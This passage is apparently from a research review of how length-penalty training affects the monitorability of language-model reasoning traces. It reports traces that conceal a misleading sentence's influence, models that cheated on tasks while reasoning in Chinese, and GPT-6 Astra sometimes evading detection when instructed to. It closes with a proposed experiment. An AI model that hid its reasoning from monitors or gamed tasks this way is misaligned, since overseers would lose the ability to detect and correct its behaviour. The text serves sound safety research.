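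Training lowered this gain significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations. L1 shortened Olmo's traces by about 70% and lowered its gain from 38.4% to about 21%. But when the Kimi reward shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 65%, the model's gain rose from 29.8% to 33.1%. ThinkPrune shortened the same model's traces by 42% without lowering the gain.

Most of the losses came from models that had become less consistent. If a model answers yes on 60% of its attempts at a question and no on the rest, even a perfect account of one attempt cannot reliably predict the next. Across the 15 combinations, changes in the gain correlated at 0.87 with changes in consistency and at 0.46 with changes in trace length.

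On questions about diabetes, for example, Olmo before training predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and almost never for anyone else. In its traces, it named glucose as the deciding factor. After training with L1 at the middle budget, it still described glucose as the main risk factor, but it predicted diabetes in about half its attempts for patients in the prediabetic range and a quarter for those with normal glucose. The gain fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

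Each trace might describe its own attempt accurately even if the next attempt reaches another conclusion. This is different from a trace that hides the model's reasons, but it is still a serious problem for someone who uses a trace to predict how a model will treat other patients.

Training also made the traces less useful in some cases. When the model gave different answers to two similar questions, reading the first trace made the predictor 2 to 3 points less accurate even before training. In 10 of the 15 combinations, training reduced accuracy on these cases by a further 3 to 8 points. A reader would most need help with these cases, because a small difference between two patients changed the model's answer.

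### Influences that stay visible and influences that disappear

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also applied OpenAI's monitorability score to two kinds of outside influence. The first was information about what a user wanted to hear. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, even though traces became up to 70% shorter. The shortest traces often began by summarising the user's views, which gave the monitor the evidence it needed.

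The second set consisted of 150 medical questions, each with a misleading sentence, such as a claim that most of the model's colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. Most trained models lost 0.1 or less, but with L1's smallest budget of 512 tokens, all three lost more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

The short traces hid the misleading sentence's influence in two ways. Qwen3-8B's traces ignored the sentence in 40% of the responses that followed it, up from 6% before training, according to the monitor. Qwen3-4B's traces more often mentioned the sentence but presented it as confirmation of a medical argument, and the share that did so rose from 11% to 37%.

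A keyword search would count Qwen3-4B's traces as mentioning the influence, but a judge looking for stated reliance would not. This makes the result hard to reconcile with the earlier hint test, in which a length penalty made another version of Qwen3-4B disclose its reliance on hints more often. One possible reason for the difference is that L1 states the token budget in the prompt, so the model is told to be brief during the test itself, whereas the other penalty applied only during training. The two experiments also used different questions and hints, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause.

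Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that the loss of monitorability depended more on how far training had shortened a model's traces than on their final length. Olmo with the smallest L1 budget wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B with ThinkPrune, but Olmo scored 0.49 on the medical questions and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. A developer therefore cannot assume that one token count will keep every model's traces informative.

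### Traces that are hard to read

Language models were the judges, predictors and monitors in all these experiments, so the scores do not show that a person could follow the traces. A length penalty can make traces harder to read without removing any information.

In an earlier study by MacDermott and colleagues, which Lewis-Lim and colleagues discuss, a penalty on the number of words had no consistent effect on monitorability, but models learned to cheat on their tasks while reasoning in Chinese. A likely reason for the use of Chinese is that it is written without spaces between words, so a simple counter may treat a whole sentence as one word. Someone who reads Chinese could still follow the trace.

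Reinforcement learning could also favour a denser style within one language. Guan and colleagues point out that ordinary language is not the most compact way to store information, so pressure on length may push models towards more efficient ways of writing. They mention reports of traces with odd grammar and unusual tokens. In one of their own examples, the model seems to apply a known theorem without naming it, and the text is so confusing that the trace counts as unmonitorable.

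Guan and colleagues do not score legibility separately. They argue that the monitorability score should fall if strange wording hides something important. This is reasonable when another model does the monitoring. But a capable model may understand text that a human reader can't, so a high score is not enough for someone who plans to read the traces themselves.

TokenSkip creates this problem more directly because it removes connecting words, so a reader has to work out how the remaining numbers relate. Early exit leaves the wording readable but can remove the steps that justify the answer.

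### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection during harmful tasks, it sometimes succeeded.

These tests were mostly adversarial and do not show that Astra tries to avoid monitoring in normal use. OpenAI found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. It also found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, which suggests that the risk applies mainly to tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI still concluded that developers need ways to check a model's behaviour without relying on its trace.

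The finding added to a dispute over the report that Astra uses looping. Critics worry that a model that does more work before each word leaves less of its reasoning in the trace. They also worry that even if Astra loops only a little, its success could encourage companies to build models that loop much more, and that competition could make it hard to return to designs with more visible reasoning.

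However, Pachocki's statement about the depth of Astra's computation suggests that Astra's architecture may not differ much from that of earlier models. OpenAI had also warned in 2025 that larger models have more opportunity to reason internally, and it did not mention looping.

Training could also have caused the drop in monitorability, since the methods and data that Raschka credits for most of Astra's improvement may have changed what the model puts in its traces. Astra's lower token use may also have contributed. OpenAI's safety overview does not separate these explanations, so the drop is not evidence that looping reduced monitorability. The concern about precedent applies whatever caused the drop, because a model with many more loops could do much more computation that does not appear in its trace.

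### Training one model with and without a penalty

A better test of length penalties would compare copies of one reasoning model. One copy would get no further training, a second would get reinforcement learning for correct answers alone, and the others would get the same reinforcement learning plus penalties that shorten their traces to, for example, a half and a quarter of the original length.

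Researchers would then test every copy on several behaviours:

- Following a planted hint.
- Adjusting advice to please the user.
- Cheating on an impossible programming task.
- Leaving out part of a long but routine task.

Researchers would need many attempts at each question, with and without the influence, to separate its effect from chance. They would score each trace separately on whether it mentions the influence, whether it gives the influence as a reason, and whether it allows a monitor to detect the behaviour. People would read a sample of traces without knowing which copy of the model wrote each one, and report whether they could follow the argument.

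To control for length, the researchers would compare traces of similar length from different copies on the same questions. The questions must match because a model's short traces tend to come from easier questions. If the penalised copies revealed less only when their traces were shorter, the missing text would be the likely cause. If they revealed less even at equal length, the penalty would have changed what the model includes in its traces. If the copy trained without a penalty showed the same decline, the cause would be the reinforcement learning itself.
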